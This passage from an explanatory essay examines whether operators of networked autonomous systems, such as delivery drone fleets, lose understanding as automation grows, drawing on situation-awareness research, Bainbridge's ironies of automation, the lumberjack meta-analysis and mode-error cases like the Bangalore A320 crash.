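# Whether operators understand networked autonomous systems less as those systems grow more capable

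## The question, the systems and how understanding is measured

A networked autonomous system is a set of machines or programs that exchange information and act on their own decisions, so that what each one does depends on the others. Examples include fleets of delivery drones, military swarms, automated power grids and groups of AI agents that divide up office work. Nearly all of them have operators, the people who supervise the running system and step in when something goes wrong. Since the early 1980s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have warned that automation can leave operators knowing less about the process they supervise. Researchers still dispute whether that loss grows as systems become more capable, and whether better design could prevent it. These questions are hard to settle partly because "intelligent" and "understand" each have several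 meanings.

### A pilot with ten drones

Trevor Wischnewsky is a remote pilot in command for Flytrex, a company whose six-rotor drones carry orders to homes and businesses within three miles of their base in the Dallas area. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review, he follows the deliveries from an operations centre through GPS, laser and sensor readings rather than flying the drones himself, monitoring up to ten at the busiest times. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone took off, and he intervened and got it back safely.

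Flytrex shares this airspace with Amazon, Zipline and Wing, the drone company owned by Alphabet. The companies' computers exchange "flight intent", meaning the path a drone is about to fly and when, and automatically adjust routes to avoid conflicts. Flytrex counted about 8,000 deliveries by Flytrex and Wing in overlapping airspace during January and February 2026, with no conflicts, according to its company announcement in sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). In the town of Wylie, a Wing facility is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Exchanging flight intent makes the separate drones a network. A Flytrex drone may take a longer route because a competitor's drone already holds the direct path, and an operator who wants to explain the detour has to know about the competitor's drone.

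Wing's pilots work in much the same way. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes people in an office in one state overseeing flights in another, without a joystick or camera feed. The software plans the routes, checks each aircraft's health and flags faults. The pilots watch the weather, other traffic and the state of the whole system, and respond to alerts.

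Engineers call this supervisory control. In Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control*, one or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer", and the computer closes the control loop with the physical task. Closing a loop means repeatedly measuring, comparing the result with a target and correcting. A drone does this many times a second to hold its course in a gust, without human involvement. The operator works in a slower loop around that one, planning the flight, setting limits, watching, diagnosing faults, intervening and learning from what happened.

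The slow loop may soon have to take in far more aircraft. Under current US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waivers, one operation might manage a handful of simultaneous flights. That could rise to 100 or 200 under the agency's proposed rule for drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to AIN's *drone industry faces talent crunch* (2026). "Flight coordinators" would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, and the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says they would need no pilot certificate from the agency. They would give high-level commands through the automation rather than fly by hand. Some commenters objected that this removed the safety backstop of a human at the controls, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, and the industry was still waiting on 30 November (Gayed, *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*,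 2026). Companies are planning for large numbers in the meantime. Zipline wants approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*, 2026).

### Four things that "more intelligent" can mean

Describing all this as fleets becoming more intelligent conflates at least four quantities. An imaginary fleet of ten drones is enough to show how they differ.

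Capability is how well and how widely a system achieves its goals. Suppose the owner installs a better route planner and parcels arrive four minutes sooner. This change raises only the system's capability. The operator has as much to do as before, because the old planner also chose routes without asking anyone. The drones break down just as often, and the same ten aircraft exchange the same messages.

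The degree of automation is an ordinal measure of how much of a task the machine performs and how late in the task it does so. The stages are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system's degree of automation can rise without the system becoming more capable. Suppose the software for a fleet of delivery drones used to propose each change of route and wait for the operator to press "accept", and an update removes the button. If she had always pressed it promptly, the drones fly the same paths as before and are no better at delivering parcels.

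Reliability is how consistently the system does what its designers built it to do. New batteries that fail half as often raise reliability without changing the planner, the operator's duties or the links between drones. The last quantity is how many parts the system has and how they are connected. Suppose a competitor opens a depot nearby with ten drones and joins the exchange of routes. The first fleet still delivers the same parcels with the same software, and usually just as quickly, but the path of each drone now depends on nineteen other aircraft instead of nine.

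These separations are a little idealised. Fewer battery failures also mean a few more completed deliveries, so a gain in reliability slightly raises capability. In practice, the quantities also tend to rise together, because a company with a better planner buys more drones and removes the "accept" button in the same year. An operator who finds the new fleet harder to follow than the old one may be right, but her experience won't show which change was responsible.

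In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), Mica Endsley, the human-factors researcher whose work dominates this subject, distinguishes the level of autonomy from robustness (the range of conditions the automation can handle), span of control (the range of functions it covers) and granularity of control (the level of detail at which a person gives instructions). Granularity ranges from steering a drone by hand to stating a goal, such as clearing the evening's orders by nine, and letting the software work out the rest.

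### Comprehension

An operator understands a system when she can say what it is doing and why, and can predict what it will do next, in as much detail as her job requires. Someone supervising ten drones doesn't need to know the speed of each rotor, so not knowing it should not count as a loss of understanding.

The standard account of what an operator knows at a given moment is Endsley's three-level model of situation awareness, which Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, recommends to people who test military systems. The first level is perceiving the current state: drone seven is heading west with 40 per cent of its battery left. The second is understanding what that means, which might be that drone seven has left its planned route and has little charge to spare for a detour. The third is projecting what comes next: it will reach its reserve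 before it reaches the customer, and in about two minutes it will turn for home. (Endsley's own name for the second level is "comprehension", a narrower use of the word than the one above.)

Situation awareness depends on a mental model, the operator's internal picture of how the system works. Endsley explains in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that this model directs the operator's attention to the readings that matter and lets her combine them into an understanding and a forecast. A mental model lasts for months, while situation awareness goes out of date in minutes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew much the same distinction in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before these terms were common. She separated an operator's long-term knowledge of an industrial process from a "working storage" of its present state, which consists less of raw readings than of predictions and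 decisions already worked out. Working storage takes time to fill, and she observed that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Either the model or the awareness can fail alone. An experienced pilot who has just sat down at the controls has a good model but no awareness yet. Another pilot may believe that drones always yield to the aircraft on their right, when in fact they yield to whichever aircraft filed its route first. That pilot can read every number on the screen correctly and still predict the wrong turn.

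Transparency is a property of the system rather than the person. It is the extent to which a system shows its state, its reasons and its expected next actions. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, match these three kinds of display to Endsley's three levels. They add that transparency does not guarantee awareness, which also depends on timing, attention and the demands of the task. For example, a pilot who is looking at another drone can miss an on-screen explanation for a detour.

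An operator may also be able to predict, explain or intervene in a system's behaviour without being able to do the other two. Suppose she has noticed that at about six every evening the drones bound for one street swing north. She can predict the swing reliably but can't explain it. The drones swing north because a competitor's dinner rush fills the direct route, so her prediction fails without warning on the evening when the competitor is closed. An operator can also explain an event that she couldn't have predicted. If a drone turns back and its log records a gust above the safety limit, the gust fully explains why it turned back, though nobody could have predicted the exact minute.

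Intervening requires less understanding than either in some settings and more in others. An operator can order every drone to land without knowing why three of them are circling, because landing a drone does little harm. When stopping is dangerous or expensive, as in Bainbridge's example of an aircraft in the air, operators have to stabilise the process, and for that they usually need to know what is wrong with it. Bainbridge also pointed to failures in pressurised-water nuclear reactors that unfold within a few seconds, too fast for operators to respond however well they understand them.

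### Measuring it

None of this can be observed directly, and Mantua notes that operational testing has no single standard method or metric for situation awareness. She reports that greater awareness goes with better performance and fewer errors. But good performance is weakest as evidence of awareness in the systems at issue here, because a capable fleet can deliver its parcels on time whether or not the operator understands what it is doing.

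The best-known direct method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley (1988) introduced in *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)*. The operator works in a simulator that freezes without warning. The displays go blank, and she answers questions at all three levels, such as which drones are low on charge, which are off their routes and which will need attention in the next few minutes. The researcher scores her answers against the simulator's own record. The method is objective, and it identifies operators who wrongly believe they are well informed. Its weakness is that it has to stop the task, which is impossible with a real fleet in flight. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded brain activity during simulated tasks, partly in the hope of finding a measure that does not interrupt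 the work. SAGAT also samples only the moments and questions that the researcher chose, and it rewards memory, so an operator who knows where on the screen to look may do badly once the displays are blank.

Forward prediction tests whether the operator knows what the drones will do next, as well as what they are doing now. The researcher stops the simulation, has the operator write down what each drone will do over the next two minutes, then resumes it and compares the predictions with what happens. The percentage of correct predictions can overstate understanding, because most of the time nothing changes. If the drones carry on as before in 95 of 100 intervals, an operator who always writes "carries on" is right 95 per cent of the time without understanding anything. A fairer score is (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the operator's proportion of correct predictions and b is the proportion she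 would get right by always predicting no change. This gives her improvement over that baseline as a share of the most she could have improved. With p = 0.96 and b = 0.95, the score is 0.2. Even a high score does not establish that the operator knows why the drones act as they do, as the case of the six o'clock swing shows.

Fault diagnosis tests come closer to measuring what operators are there to do. The researcher plants a fault, such as a GPS receiver that drifts slowly to one side, and records whether the operator notices, how long she takes and what cause she names. This tests explanation under conditions similar to real work. But researchers can only plant faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault in training, and the same limit applies to tests. She also warned that practice in recognising known faults does not prepare people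 for new ones, so an operator may pass by matching symptoms to names. The method also reveals little about how well operators understand the system during long periods when nothing is broken.

The easiest method is self-report, in which operators rate their own awareness on a scale, even after a live shift. But in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between subjective and objective measures of awareness. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported growing more complacent. Self-report is therefore poor evidence of understanding, but it is still useful as a measure of confidence, which determines whether an operator looks more closely.

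Studies that use different methods can therefore produce different results for the same display without any of them being wrong. Li and colleagues repeat the usual advice to combine several methods, since no single measure captures all three levels.

### Bainbridge's ironies and Endsley's conundrum

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her central irony is that the operator's contribution may become "more crucial" as the control system becomes more advanced, and several other ironies support it.

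Two ironies concern the designer, who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove her. First, the designer's own errors become a major source of operating problems. Second, the operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them.

Other ironies concern the operator's task of taking over from the automation. Skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing what happens, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they ought to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.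 Her last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

The irony that bears most directly on comprehension concerns the human monitor, whose task Bainbridge called "impossible". People cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so alarms are needed, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Even an operator who never tired could not check in real time that the computer was following its rules correctly, because the company installed it to make better decisions than she does, faster and with more factors in view. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, it makes little sense to rely on hers.

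Three decades of experiments later, Endsley (2017) summed up the evidence in *From Here to Autonomy* as the automation conundrum. As designers give a system more automation and make that automation more "reliable and robust", she wrote, its supervisors become less likely to notice important information and to be capable of taking control by hand when they have to. By more automation she means that machines perform more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels and over longer sequences of tasks. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists the causes she had in mind. Operators become complacent when nothing goes wrong, trust the automation too much and get bored, and these problems grow as the automation improves.

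The conundrum concerns the amount of automation and its dependability, although it is often repeated as a claim that smarter machines are harder to understand. A simple controller that never fails could make an operator just as inattentive as a sophisticated one. The word "robust" somewhat blurs the line between dependability and capability, since capability includes handling a wider range of conditions. But every cause on the list works through the operator's attention and trust, and none requires the machine's reasoning to be hard to follow. Endsley made the claim about intelligence separately, six years later, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, where she argued that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less able people are to understand it. She also gave different reasons, which were that machine learning leaves no readable rules and that the learned behaviour may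 keep changing.

### Inherent limit, design failure and trade-off

If operators do understand a more capable system less, there are two opposed explanations. The loss of understanding is an inherent limit if no redesign could remove it without reducing the system's capability. It is a design failure if a different interface, architecture or training would do so.

Let U(k) be the best comprehension that any design and training could give the operator of a system with capability k, let u be the comprehension an actual operator has, and let R be the comprehension her job requires. If u is below R but U(k) is not, the shortfall is a design failure. If U(k) is also below R, there is an inherent limit, and bad design may well push u below U(k).

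In the drone example, it would be a design failure if the screen showed that drone seven had turned north but left out the competitor's flight that made it turn. One extra line of text would fix this. Much of Endsley's advice assumes cases of this sort. She asks designers to make mode changes obvious, to keep the automation consistent and simple, and to fit displays to the operator's goals and mental models. The limit would be inherent if the turn resulted from so many mutual adjustments among 200 aircraft that no true explanation was short enough to read in time. Whether behaviour that arises from interaction is really like this is an empirical question.

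The remaining possibility is a trade-off, in which the owner gives up some performance so that operators can understand the system. The fleet's owner could replace negotiated routes with fixed one-way corridors for every drone. Any operator could then say where each drone was going and why, but the parcels would arrive later. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a rate, "which the operator can follow", even when that is not the most technically efficient way. In the notation, the owner accepts a lower k to reach a point where U(k) meets R. A trade-off in this sense presupposes an inherent limit at the original capability, but the owner can escape that limit by accepting a loss, which might be as small as four minutes on a pizza delivery or as large as most of the system's value.

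Nobody can observe U(k), because experimenters see only particular operators using the designs built so far. One redesign that restores comprehension at full capability is enough to establish a design failure, but an unsuccessful redesign is consistent with both explanations.

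## What operators lose when automation takes over their tasks

Researchers have studied the handover of work to machines longer than any other cause of lost comprehension. Human-factors researchers say an operator is "out of the loop" when she watches a machine do what she used to control directly. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is her slow or mistaken response when she has to take control back. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, apply the term to three jobs. A supervisor oversees a computer that runs the process and steps in if the computer errs. A monitor scans displays for a critical event, such as a temperature moving out of range. A passive information processor works out what another controller is doing and accepts or rejects it. Kaber and Endsley think people do all three jobs badly because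 none involves acting on the process from moment to moment.

### From handover to takeover

Suppose a remote pilot used to choose a diversion whenever weather closed a drone's direct route, and a new planner now chooses it. To make that choice, she had to check the wind, the battery and the nearby traffic. Now nothing she does depends on those readings, so she checks fewer of them, and less often. If the planner is highly reliable, she has even less reason to check.

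An operator also takes in less of what she reads than of what she works out herself. People remember material better when they produce it than when they only read it, a finding psychologists call the generation effect. A pilot who works out a diversion has compared the alternatives and knows why she rejected them. If she reads an automated planner's diversion instead, she can agree with it without considering any alternative.

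The operator's situation awareness lapses within minutes of her last proper look at the fleet. Her mental model of the fleet lasts longer, but it stops being corrected, because she no longer makes decisions whose results might surprise her. Over months she also loses her skill at diverting drones quickly. When the planner fails in a storm, all of these losses affect her at once. She has to find out where everything is before she can decide what to do, and then she has to do it without recent practice.

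Kaber and Endsley illustrate the last stage with two airline accidents. On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, the autopilot made up for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In Detroit in 1987, the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set. They had relied on an automatic warning that failed to sound, and all but one of the people on board died.

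An experiment can separate the steps of this account in a way that accidents cannot. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make recommendations. They varied how much control participants kept, then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control participants had kept. Boredom or misplaced trust could have produced a similar loss, but Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

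Skill decay is harder to study in the laboratory. Kaber and Endsley's experiment consisted of four ten-minute trials, which were too short for skills to fade. Laboratory results are therefore evidence about operators' awareness and their first moments after taking back control. The claim that skills fade over years of monitoring rests more on what Bainbridge and others observed in plants and cockpits.

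### Four stages and a ranking

To test whether more automation means less awareness, researchers must first define "more automation". They usually consider which of the four task stages introduced earlier are automated, and how much the machine does within each. In the drone example, software might highlight aircraft with weak batteries at the acquisition stage, work out which of them cannot get home at the analysis stage, recommend a landing site at the selection stage, and land the drone at the last stage. Within the selection stage, software that offers three landing sites does less than software that picks one and acts unless the pilot objects.

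One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more of the work at the same stage, does the same amount of work but reaches a later stage, or is ahead on both counts. The scheme can't rank a system that does a lot of analysis against one that does a little selecting, because there is no common unit for the two. It also doesn't measure how far apart the ranked systems are.

Kaber and Endsley used a similar division (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to define ten levels, from manual control to full automation. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes as they moved towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. In some trials the computer handed control back without warning for a minute at a time, and in others the simulation froze while students answered SAGAT questions about its current state. Students addressed the most boxes when the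 computer only helped carry out their decisions. They addressed fewer when it also helped devise the strategy, which Kaber and Endsley attributed to overload. But more automation reduced the number of boxes that reached the deadline, which was highest under manual control.

However, situation awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation in Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which also tested a range of levels on a dynamic control task. Automation that takes over work also frees attention, and some people use that attention to understand what is happening.

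### The lumberjack trade-off

Individual experiments gave conflicting results, so researchers pooled them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe how three of them and another researcher did this for 18 experiments in a meta-analysis published in 2014. They were testing the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. If the effect holds, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after a failure, because operators have lost awareness. On average, the results matched this prediction.

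| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which compares orderings. Among all pairs of conditions within one experiment, C is the number in which the more automated condition scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. Without ties, tau is (C − D)/(C + D). If awareness falls at each step across three degrees of automation, the more automated condition scores lower in all three pairs and tau is −1. If awareness falls only at the highest degree, the more automated condition scores lower in two pairs and ties in the third, and tau corrected for ties is −.82.

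The researchers ranked two conditions differently only if the original experiment had reported a statistically significant difference between them, and otherwise counted them as tied. They had little choice, since few of the experiments reported effect sizes. As a result, tau does not measure how much awareness people lost. A small, consistent loss and a large one both give −1, and a real loss in an experiment too small to detect it gives 0. An average of −.294 does not mean that operators lost 29 per cent of their awareness, or that each step of automation reduces it by a fixed amount.

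The awareness figure is based on eleven experiments. Five found a loss, four found no difference and two found a gain. The most negative value, a tau of −1, came from an experiment that was still unpublished at the time. Without it, the average tau is −.22 with a one-tailed p of about .10, which is not significant by the usual standard. The experiments also measured awareness in different ways. Some used direct questions, such as SAGAT, while others inferred poor awareness from errors, such as following the automation's bad advice. But an operator may also follow bad advice because she is busy or has instructions to comply.

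The most cited practical finding comes from six experiments in which the degree of automation crossed from analysing information to selecting actions. In these experiments, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that operators are much more vulnerable once the machine selects actions for them, which fits the generation effect. They advised designers who worry about takeovers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

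The −.90 rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments behind it measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. Three of the six assessed awareness, of which one found a loss and two found no difference. The threshold is a plausible hypothesis about takeovers, but there is even less evidence that comprehension drops sharply at the same point.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

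All five experiments that found a loss of awareness used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four experiments in the meta-analysis that used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots instead. Three of these had a value for awareness, which was zero in each case. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the lumberjack effect might hold for tasks a student can learn in a few hours but not for complex work.

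In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment in which eight licensed operating crews worked through plant procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear power plant. The crews worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During a routine test of the pressure relief system, one relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue to its next step, and the crew had to notice the problem and close a separate block valve. The fault mattered again later, when a disturbance and then a reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use.

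On the lumberjack account, crews with more automation should have been less aware and handled the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found that awareness rose as automation increased, and that automation had no significant effect on workload or on how crews handled the fault. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give the awareness result as p = .05, with an effect size of 0.30, large by the usual conventions.

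The slides also describe less clear-cut studies with similar results. In an earlier experiment with automated procedures, routine work became more efficient and awareness did not change. However, most of the participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. In an exploratory study from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with its failures. Plant experts searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these cases and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

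Jamieson and Skraaning also came to doubt that automation can be ranked on a single scale. They tried to reclassify six realistic plant scenarios by degree of automation, using counts and durations of automatic activity, and found that almost any classification was possible depending on the formula. A working plant contains controllers, interlocks, protection systems and programmed sequences that operate in changing combinations. They also cite airlines that ranked their cockpit automation in fixed levels and later dropped the scheme, because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system on and off independently. A single scale may suit a laboratory task designed around it better than it suits a plant or a fleet.

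### The reply, and what counts as a failure

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear experiment.

The first problem with the test was that the relief valve failed while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when operators lose the automation they rely on, and a working procedure system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A proper test would have removed the procedure system without warning or made it recommend wrong steps.

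After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant parameters were, and the researchers measured awareness by comparing these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues also rejected this measure, pointing out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning have since answered that freezing a realistic scenario to ask questions disrupts the work, and that the meta-analysis itself accepted indirect signs of awareness. The second point is a fair complaint about consistency, but the measure is still flawed, because knowing which parameters matter is closer to having a good mental model than to being aware of the plant's present state. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that automation improved awareness.

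The third objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the crews' own opinions. With more automation, operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop difficulty. Both results were statistically stronger than the awareness result. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the crews' unfamiliarity with the new system, or dislike of it, might explain these reports. Operators are poor judges of their own awareness, so their ratings cannot establish that they had lost it. Still, a designer would want to know why licensed professionals reported trouble with what was being tested.

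Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection better, by adding data from two further scenarios in the same series. This gave the analysis a statistical power of .94, and they still found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Power depends on the size of the effect one hopes to detect, so a small decline remains possible.

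Finally, Wickens and colleagues noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance, which is one side of the trade-off that the lumberjack effect describes. This counts against calling the study a test of the whole effect, but it matters less for the narrower question of whether operators had a poorer understanding of the plant.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson objected that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, and they used three aviation events to show what a narrow definition leaves out. They proposed distinguishing several kinds of failure. In an elementary failure, part of the automation breaks, perhaps through a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the automation may work exactly as intended, but a bad sensor or a conflict with another automatic system makes the result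 wrong. They also included breakdowns in the interaction between people and machines, such as hidden modes of operation, and mistakes by people and organisations.

Fifteen commentaries followed. Endsley agreed with most of the objections from Wickens and colleagues, but she accepted the stuck valve as representative of many real automation failures. She also noted that some of the supposedly contrary experiments were small, and one had only six participants. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to broaden the analysis further and treat a failure as belonging to a system of several people and several machines. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed.

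This distinction matters in practice for networked systems. Suppose a competitor's computer sends out a wrong flight path and a fleet's planner routes ten drones around an aircraft that isn't there. The planner has followed its rules on bad information, and its operator has to work out which of the two companies' systems to doubt. A test in which the automation stops and hands back control, as in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, does not show how well she would do this. The correlation of −.337 comes from complete breakdowns after which people had to do the task by hand, so it is an uncertain guide to failures caused by bad information.

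AI assistants raise the same problem of how to divide the work, but less visibly. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a person's analysis when they mean only to support it. When an assistant delivers a conclusion, its user can only approve or reject it, which makes her the passive information processor that Kaber and Endsley described. Holmberg and colleagues expect users to reflect and learn less as a result. Their argument applies the older mechanism to a new tool, and testing it requires the same kind of evidence, which is people's understanding measured before and after the assistant goes wrong.

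### Capability or the division of tasks

These experiments changed how the work was divided between person and machine. None made the machine better while keeping the person's share of the work the same. Routine performance usually improved as the machine did more, so capability and the degree of automation rose together, and a correlation with one is easily mistaken for a correlation with the other.

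In two experiments by Endsley and Kaber, routine performance and situation awareness both improved with more automation, so better performance does not have to reduce awareness. Other experiments divided the same job between pilot and computer in different ways. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes pilots who located and attacked targets with varying amounts of help. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. Response time is only indirect evidence of understanding, but the pilots responded faster because they kept part of the work, and this did not require making the computer worse at finding targets.

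This mechanism depends on how tasks are divided. Capability affects it indirectly, because a company with a better planner has more reason to stop consulting its pilots.

Whether the loss is also a design failure depends on how much performance the fleet loses when the operator gets some of the work back. If the pilot can choose among three good diversions as fast as the drones need them, the fleet loses nothing and the old arrangement was a poor design. If the drones have to circle while she decides, the owner faces a trade-off. The positive correlation between automation and routine performance suggests that this will often happen. The meta-analysis found no middle degree of automation that gives the benefits without the losses, and its researchers doubted that any division of tasks could secure both the best routine performance and the best awareness.

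The division of work can change during the day, however. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats a task's level of autonomy as something that can change over time as needed. A pilot could plan the diversions herself on quiet afternoons and leave them to the planning software during the dinner rush. She would get regular practice and some first-hand knowledge of how the fleet behaves, though a few deliveries would be slower. But if the software failed during the dinner rush, she would still have to find out where the drones were.

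## Hidden system states and what clearer displays restore

How long the operator takes to find the drones depends partly on what the software has been showing her. An operator can watch a machine closely and still lose track of what it is doing if it changes its behaviour or compensates for a fault and nothing on the screen alerts her.

Suppose one of the six motors on drone seven is wearing out. The flight controller runs the others harder to keep the drone level, so its path on the pilot's map looks normal. She sees nothing wrong until the controller has no more power to add and the drone tips over.

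A change of mode can also mislead the pilot. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a command. For example, the command to descend might bring a drone down gently in delivery mode and fast in emergency mode. A pilot makes a mode error when she gives a command that suits one mode while the drone is in another.

Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that modern airliners had made the problem worse. An airliner's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing, changes mode when the pilot tells it to, but also when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or when the pilot is about to put the aircraft into an unsafe state. A pilot can therefore end up in the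 wrong mode without touching anything, and the error is then a failure to step in.

### The descent into Bangalore

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. According to Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the crew had set a target altitude, and when the aircraft came within 200 feet of it, the automation entered a phase called ALTITUDE ACQUISITION. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, probably expecting only to change the target. During ALTITUDE ACQUISITION, however, this also put the aircraft into a mode called OPEN DESCENT.

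In OPEN DESCENT the engines go to idle, and the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Without engine power, the aircraft could hold the selected speed only by descending steeply. The mode also ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. The cockpit displays showed the active mode, but a pilot who expected no change had little reason to check them. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

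Sarter and Woods had to infer what the pilot believed, but the design of the controls is clearer. The aircraft could enter OPEN DESCENT in at least three ways. A pilot could choose it deliberately by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob had the same effect, but only if the aircraft was in EXPEDITE mode. During ALTITUDE ACQUISITION, selecting a lower altitude was enough by itself. To predict what a knob would do, the pilot had to know both the current mode and the rule that applied in it.

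*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves and predicting what comes next. These three difficulties roughly match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A label on the screen helps operators identify the mode, but it does much less for a pilot who reads "OPEN DESCENT" correctly and has forgotten that that mode ignores altitude limits.

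Designers add modes because they are useful. Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods of changing altitude, at different levels of automation, each suited to different circumstances. Having these options makes the system more capable, but each one also gives the pilot more rules to learn and another state to track.

Sarter and Woods tested how well airline pilots knew the automation's rules by having twenty of them fly a simulated mission with planned surprises. When the pilots had to abort a take-off, thirteen did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they failed to disconnect it and take full manual control. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Later, on final approach, the radio signal that guides the descent disappeared. About half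 the pilots did not know how this would affect the flight management system, and many had difficulty noticing that the signal was gone.

Some pilots knew the relevant facts but could not use them in time. In the debriefing, 15 per cent of those who had missed the autothrottle could describe which modes had been active during the take-off. On a multiple-choice test, they would have appeared to have a sound mental model.

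Sarter and Woods blamed both faulty mental models and opaque displays. To improve the displays, they suggested sounds or vibrations to signal mode changes, and a visual display of what the automation had done and would do next. To improve the mental models, they recommended training pilots to apply their knowledge in realistic situations, and building systems with fewer and simpler modes. They recognised that designers might resist the last suggestion, because customers want different options and the most efficient way to fly varies with conditions. Removing modes could therefore reduce capability, which would be a trade-off in the sense defined earlier.

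### Norman's case for feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued most clearly that such losses are design failures. He said critics were wrong to blame automation itself. Automatic equipment works well in normal conditions but gives too little feedback to the people responsible for the whole task, so they are unprepared when it reaches its limits.

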